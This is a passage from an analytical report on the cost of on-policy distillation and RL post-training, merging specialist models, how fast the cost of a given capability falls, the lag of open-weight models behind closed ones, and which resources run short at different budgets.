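Here S(v) is the probability the student gives to token v, T(v) is the teacher's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D measures how much higher the student's probability is than the teacher's, averaged over the tokens the student would write. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

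Suppose the student has just written a doubtful step and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Score, ln(T ÷ S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.25 |
| "Wait" | 0.2 | 0.7 | +1.25 |
| "Then" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

D is 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 1.25 + 0, or about 0.63. In the simplest version, the trainer uses the score of the token the student wrote as that token's advantage, instead of the advantage GRPO would compute. If the student writes "So", the update makes "So" less likely at that point, and if it writes "Wait", the update makes "Wait" more likely.

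Scoring one token at a time gives a noisy estimate of D. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so for *DeepSeek-V4* it computed the whole sum over the vocabulary. Ma and colleagues also tried a compromise that uses only the teacher's most likely tokens.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, overlooking that the cubes would melt. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. GRPO would have given every token in the response the same penalty.

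The method also needs no answer key or test suite, so the student has no faulty check to exploit, though the student does learn the teacher's errors.

### The measured savings

The best-known comparison is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba's team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already imitated larger Qwen models, then continued training it in two ways on mathematics and code:

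| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not given |
| With RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

At $2.74 an hour, RL would cost about $49,100 and distillation about $4,900. The 1,800 hours for distillation can't include training the teacher, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. Both models score above 81% on AIME 2024, well ahead of the distilled student. Distillation beat RL here because the student learned from a much stronger model, which the RL run did not have.

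Yang and colleagues add that distillation raised pass@64 on both AIME exams and RL did not, which they take as a sign of greater reasoning potential. Distillation raised the score from 90.0% to 93.3% on one exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other, a gain of one problem out of 30 on each.

Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the main result. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 published examples, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. This step used 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs $640 to $2,600 on H100s at 5% to 20% utilization. The lab extrapolates that fine-tuning on examples alone would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. That would take 9 times as much compute if the examples already exist and about 30 times as much if a teacher model has to write them.

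The preparation, including generating the 400,000 examples with the teacher, took more than seven times as much compute as the distillation that followed. A group can avoid most of that preparation by downloading the examples or starting from a model that has already had this training.

Distillation may also need few tasks, which would keep their cost low. In another test, the team had the student attempt a single mathematics problem 5,120 times over 20 steps. The student roughly matched its teacher on AIME, because it learned from the teacher's scores how to reason and not just the answer to that problem.

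### Merging specialists into one model

Labs that train a specialist model for each field also use distillation to combine them into one student model. Xiaomi did this for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. The specialists and the student all start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. During merging, the student answers each problem, and the specialist for that field scores the answer.

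The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows how much of each specialist's ability the student kept:

| Test | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student gained nearly all of the coding specialist's advantage but less than a third of the web-research specialist's. For creative writing, the best available teacher was an earlier version of the student, and merging made the student worse at it.

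Ma and colleagues compared methods for merging specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, using a smaller Qwen3 model. On-policy distillation achieved 94% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 88% for a single RL run on all three fields and 82% for imitating the specialists' outputs. Adding up the specialists' weight changes, which takes no training, achieved 86% on average but only 73% in mathematics.

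In instruction following and software engineering, distillation needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples in each field to reach the specialists' level, while joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. But the distillation figure excludes the RL that produced the specialists, so a lab that merges specialists this way still pays to train them all and saves only on the last stage.

Xiaomi has since extended the method to tasks that no program can check. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), it fine-tuned some teachers on synthetic examples in fields where a reliable reward was hard to design. In part of the training, the student continued a good example from partway through, and the teacher scored the continuation.

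### Where copies fall short

Two papers from November 2026 show that a student can score high on the training tasks without having fully copied its teacher. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with a very small model and artificial arithmetic problems in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained a teacher with RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations and distilled it into a student on the same problems. The student gained 93% to 96% as much as the teacher at those lengths, but only 76% to 86% as much on problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on.

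With Qwen3-8B, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on easier mathematics tests. On competition problems, however, they scored 8.6 points below the base model they had started from, and the RL-trained teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

That result is partly due to the choice of tests, because Wang and colleagues counted a test as outside the training range if RL had noticeably lowered at least one teacher's score on it. A second experiment is more convincing, because the student lost 3 points on competition problems even though its teacher, Qwen3-32B, was better at them than the student. Training on a wider range of problems with a capable teacher removed the loss, so narrow data seems to be much of the cause.

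Skills learned separately did not always combine either. One student improved at programming and at working with long documents, but was no better than the base model at programming tasks that involved long documents.

*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) examines why some distillation runs fail. The researchers gave the same student different teachers, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Teachers of the student's own size that had been improved by RL helped a lot. Teachers with higher scores but without this RL training barely helped, even when they were larger. The RL-trained teachers made their strongest corrections at the starts of sentences and at decisions about how to proceed, while a larger share of the other teachers' strongest corrections were at digits and recalled facts. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how consistently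 the corrections push the student's weights in one direction, since conflicting corrections cancel out.

In other runs that went wrong, the student agreed more with its teacher token by token but drifted into text it could not continue sensibly, where the teacher's scores were little help. First training the student to imitate the teacher's answers made this less likely. This training hardly raised the student's accuracy by itself, but it made the later on-policy stage much more productive. Alibaba used the two methods in the same order for its smaller Qwen3 models.

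A buyer therefore can't choose a teacher from a ranking alone, and should expect to pay for some failed trials.

### Three sources of a teacher

**Models with downloadable weights** are the easiest for a less-resourced actor to distill. The developer has already paid for the RL, and anyone who can run the model can see the probability it assigns to every token. But anyone who can run it already has its abilities, so distilling it into a smaller model mainly makes those abilities cheaper to use.

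Distillation from an open teacher can also repair damage from other training. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%. A group that adds knowledge to an open model can thus restore much of what the original post-training taught it without repeating that training.

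**A developer's own larger model** gives the same full access, with no outside restrictions. Alibaba used its large Qwen3 models to train six smaller ones, and reports that this took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full four-stage process. Only a company that has already paid for a large model can use this source.

A closed model's paid interface mostly supplies text, so the buyer can only train a student model to imitate that text. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which the leading closed models' interfaces don't generally provide. This method is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

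Text can still be cheap. Grok 4's retail price in 2025 was $15 per million tokens. At that price, a thousand answers of 8,000 tokens each cost $120, and 400,000 such answers cost $48,000. Ten thousand coding attempts of 100,000 tokens each cost $15,000, not counting the charge for text the model reads.

Several developers of closed models have tried to prevent distillation by showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which keeps the full reasoning out of a student model's training data. The s1 team could copy Gemini's reasoning because Google displayed it at the time. Hiding the reasoning protects agents less well, because customers still see the commands an agent runs and the results.

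OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use also forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. A university that publishes its methods, or a company with customers to lose, has good reason to comply. A group that hides its identity may not comply, and then the provider has to detect and close its accounts.

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include the OpenAI answers that ended up in its pretraining data. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of using large numbers of fake accounts to harvest Claude's answers. Critics of the American labs reply that those labs trained on other people's writing without permission.

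Even if the accusations are true, the amount of text a developer collected doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from that text. DeepSeek and MiniMax also paid for their own large RL runs. The collected text could have reduced the cost of those runs without replacing them.

### Abilities the teacher lacks

A student trained only to agree with its teacher is not rewarded for surpassing it, and a weak teacher can make a strong student worse. When SIA-Lab, run jointly by Tsinghua University and ByteDance, distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 into a 7-billion-parameter student, the student's score fell from 56.7% to about 50%.

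Developers can get past this limit by adding some RL back. Xiaomi adds an ordinary RL advantage, multiplied by a chosen constant, to the teacher's score for each token. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a way to keep the student from being limited by any one teacher's ability. The added RL may explain why MiMo-V2-Flash slightly outscored its mathematics specialist. But the developer again needs tasks with reliable checks.

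SIA-Lab found a cheaper method. It ran RL on a small model, compared the model's probabilities before and after, and taught a larger student only the change. The lab reports that the student improved even though it was already better than the small model. Because the expensive RL step runs on the small model, the method would suit a small budget. The published example is in mathematics, and it isn't clear how far the method extends to long agent tasks. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposes a related method that extrapolates beyond the teacher's behavior. One version needs the teacher's weights from before RL, which an outsider can obtain only if the developer releases them.

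Distillation also transfers little skill at tasks the teacher was never given. To copy a model's skill at reviewing company acquisitions, a group needs realistic tasks to give it, and those are expensive to create. The teacher must also be good at the work, and even the best frontier model scored only about 50% on average on Halluminate's acquisition tasks. A group that needed better results would have to pay for RL or for experts' examples.

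## How fast the cost of a given capability falls, and what stays scarce

Matching today's best model costs far more than matching last year's. Developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, so a model as good as last year's best may already be free to download. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes costs dropping enormously once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

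### How fast costs fall

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the training compute for a given capability falls. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale, then assumed:

C = k × ln F + b

A model's capability C can be modelled as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute in FLOP, k sets how much extra compute helps, and b stands for everything else, such as better algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell about sixfold a year.

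The value of k comes from only 12 of Meta's Llama models. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold rate, and using k from Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold rate. The full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. Following the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gives about ninefold. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because a teacher model's compute isn't counted in the student's total, but distillation is one of the main ways for a poorer group to catch up.

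A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper estimates how much less training compute other models need each year to reach a given score, and it includes distilled models. For each score, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for low compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median and about 60-fold in a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year is a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

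Such a figure can leave out some of the cost, as one comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* shows. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. However, that total excludes the compute used for the larger models from which Alibaba distilled the newer one. The newer model also costs more to run, despite being smaller, because it writes so many more tokens.

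Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that the method is unreliable because its results range from 1.2-fold to more than 10,000-fold. He added that newer models reason more when used, so higher running costs offset part of the saving in training. But he agreed that threefold a year, an older estimate based on pretraining, is too low for catch-up. For one test case, he predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the next year.

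Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a model, not of training one. They multiplied the number of tokens each model needed for a benchmark by the lowest price per token on the market. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate technical progress, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because many companies can host them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold a year for this remaining decline on GPQA Diamond.

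Prices fell fastest for the hardest abilities. They fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. An estimate from MIRI is much higher, at about 82-fold a year, but it uses the price per token and doesn't account for how many more tokens newer models write.

None of these estimates isolates RL. MIRI's compute figures mostly leave out post-training, Ho and colleagues do not separate the stages of training, and Gundlach and colleagues measure only the price of using a model. Some individual RL savings have been reported, such as the one from MiniMax's loss function, but there is no estimate of how much the cost of RL falls each year.

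Better data may also explain more of the fall in cost than better algorithms do, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If so, a poorly funded group can't get the full saving just by reading papers. It also needs the data, or a model already trained on it.

### How long a smaller budget has to wait

A simple model turns a budget gap into a delay. Suppose a capability costs the leader a certain amount today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it has fallen by a factor of rᵗ. A follower whose budget is B times smaller can afford it once rᵗ = B, so:

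t = log B ÷ log r

| Follower's budget | Cost falls 3× a year | 10× a year | 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| A thousandth | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2 years |

A tenfold larger budget lets a follower reach a given capability one year sooner if costs fall tenfold a year, and more than two years sooner if they fall threefold a year.

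### Why open-weight models arrive sooner

The measured lag is much shorter than most of these delays. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's own index of cyber skills in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of judging furniture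 assembly from photos.

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. That gap is too wide for budgets alone to explain a four-month lag. If they did, the leader's budget would be only 1.4 times the follower's with costs falling threefold a year, or 3.1 times with costs falling thirtyfold.

But the gap in training compute between individual models is often closer to tenfold than a hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 (a figure it labels speculative) and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, about 11 times less. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later. Even if costs fell thirtyfold a year, the formula would predict a lag of almost nine months.

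Copying and distillation probably account for some of the difference, because the formula counts only what the follower spends.

The formula also assumes that the leader used as little compute as was possible at the time. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the index with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, another speculative figure. Less than five months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 120 times less. If the compute needed for a given score falls tenfold a year, a reduction that large should take two years. If the estimates are roughly right, xAI used far more compute than its score required, and DeepSeek could reach nearly the same score without a 120-fold fall in the compute needed.

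The gap between open and closed models may look short partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. By that ratio, a four-month gap on public benchmarks would be nearly eight months on private ones. The private tests may overstate the gap, because the companies that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

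The gap can still be large on the hardest skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes a joint British and American test in which K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. AISI warns that we cannot tell from the 4-to-7-month lag it reports whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

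An actor with fewer resources can download these models, so it benefits from a short lag without paying for it. The formula matters more for abilities that nobody releases, such as a specialist skill in private-equity contracts.

### Cheap to obtain, expensive to run

A model with free weights can still be expensive to use. Ord estimates that the first round of reasoning training added only about 1% to the cost of training a model, but that most of the headline results needed about 30 times as much computing per answer. On this view, a group that downloads a reasoning model avoids the one-time cost of reasoning training but still has to pay for the extra computing on every long answer, which is the larger expense.

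Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the high initial cost of a capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

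Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that this fall in cost will continue. A model may need some minimum size to be a good general agent, however well its developer distills it. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost may have fallen less for ordinary work than for benchmarks.

Ord and Epoch AI are describing two kinds of customer: one who always wants the best model and pays more each year, and one who can wait and pays much less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the price of reaching any fixed score fell.

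The best models can cost more and still be good value. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on a larger task. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length they complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown. An expensive agent may therefore still save money for a company that would otherwise pay an engineer, but a university group testing thousands of attempts has no such saving to offset its costs.

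Open models are often far cheaper to use than closed ones at advertised prices. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but worse on the long attack.

Those prices depend on the host keeping its chips busy by serving many customers from the same copy of the weights. A group that has retrained all the weights may have to keep its own machines running. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone fill 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, those GPUs cost $96 an hour, or about $70,000 a month, so $10,000 would pay for just over four days.

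A 14-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, which costs about $2,000 a month. Keeping the model available for six months therefore costs about $12,000, slightly more than it cost to train one in the Berkeley run. A low-rank adapter avoids much of this expense if the host lets customers share the frozen base model. Running the model only when needed also reduces the expense.

Serving could become more expensive, particularly for agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a compute shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for work with long contexts. It also predicts that the price of access to the best models will rise and that everyday users will move to smaller models, which should improve quickly.

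### What runs out first at each budget

The ranking below is a judgment based on the costs above and in earlier sections. It assumes a group that wants to improve an open model at one kind of work. The two larger budgets include salaries, but the $10,000 budget does not, so at that level the group relies on students or on staff whom someone else pays.

| Budget | Scarcest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
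|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | compute | serving | skilled staff | tasks | weights |
| $1 million | tasks | skilled staff | compute | serving | weights |
| $50 million | skilled staff | compute | weights | tasks | serving |

A group with **$10,000** can pay for about one run like TMax's, so a single failure can end the project. Compute is therefore its main constraint, and distillation, which can cost a few thousand dollars or less, is usually the better choice. Serving is the next constraint, because keeping even a small model online for six months would use up the whole budget. The group still needs someone who can debug a published recipe. Its whole budget would buy only 5 to 50 tasks at the usual prices, but public collections are enough for mathematics and code. Access to weights constrains it least, because the best free models are already too large for it to train.

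With $1 million, a group could repeat MiniMax-M1's RL run but would have little left for experiments, so a smaller model makes more sense. Compute is then no longer the tightest limit. Forty runs the size of Berkeley's would cost $460,000, while a thousand professional tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, and three engineers at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $600,000 a year. For a coding model, public repositories supply most of the tasks, so compute becomes the tightest limit again.

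With $50 million, the group can buy thousands of tasks and still rent a large cluster. But it can't quickly hire a team that has already made large runs work, and a mistake at this scale can waste millions of dollars. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) likewise argues that, for training in general, access to a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because using it well is difficult engineering that requires talented researchers.

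Compute is a close second, since Cursor's estimated compute bill for Composer 2 would take 38% to 84% of this budget. A group trying to match today's best general model would have to rank compute first, because a single frontier RL run may cost ten times its entire budget or more. Serving drops to last because a company of this size normally has customers who pay for it.

Weights rise to third place because a group with this much money can reach the limits of the model it downloaded. The final run alone for pretraining a replacement the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $22 million, and the result might be no better than the next free release.

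Model weights rank low in scarcity only as long as Chinese labs keep giving them away. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, so they may not be able to keep paying for larger models and releasing them free. If they stopped, weights would soon be the scarcest item at all three budgets.
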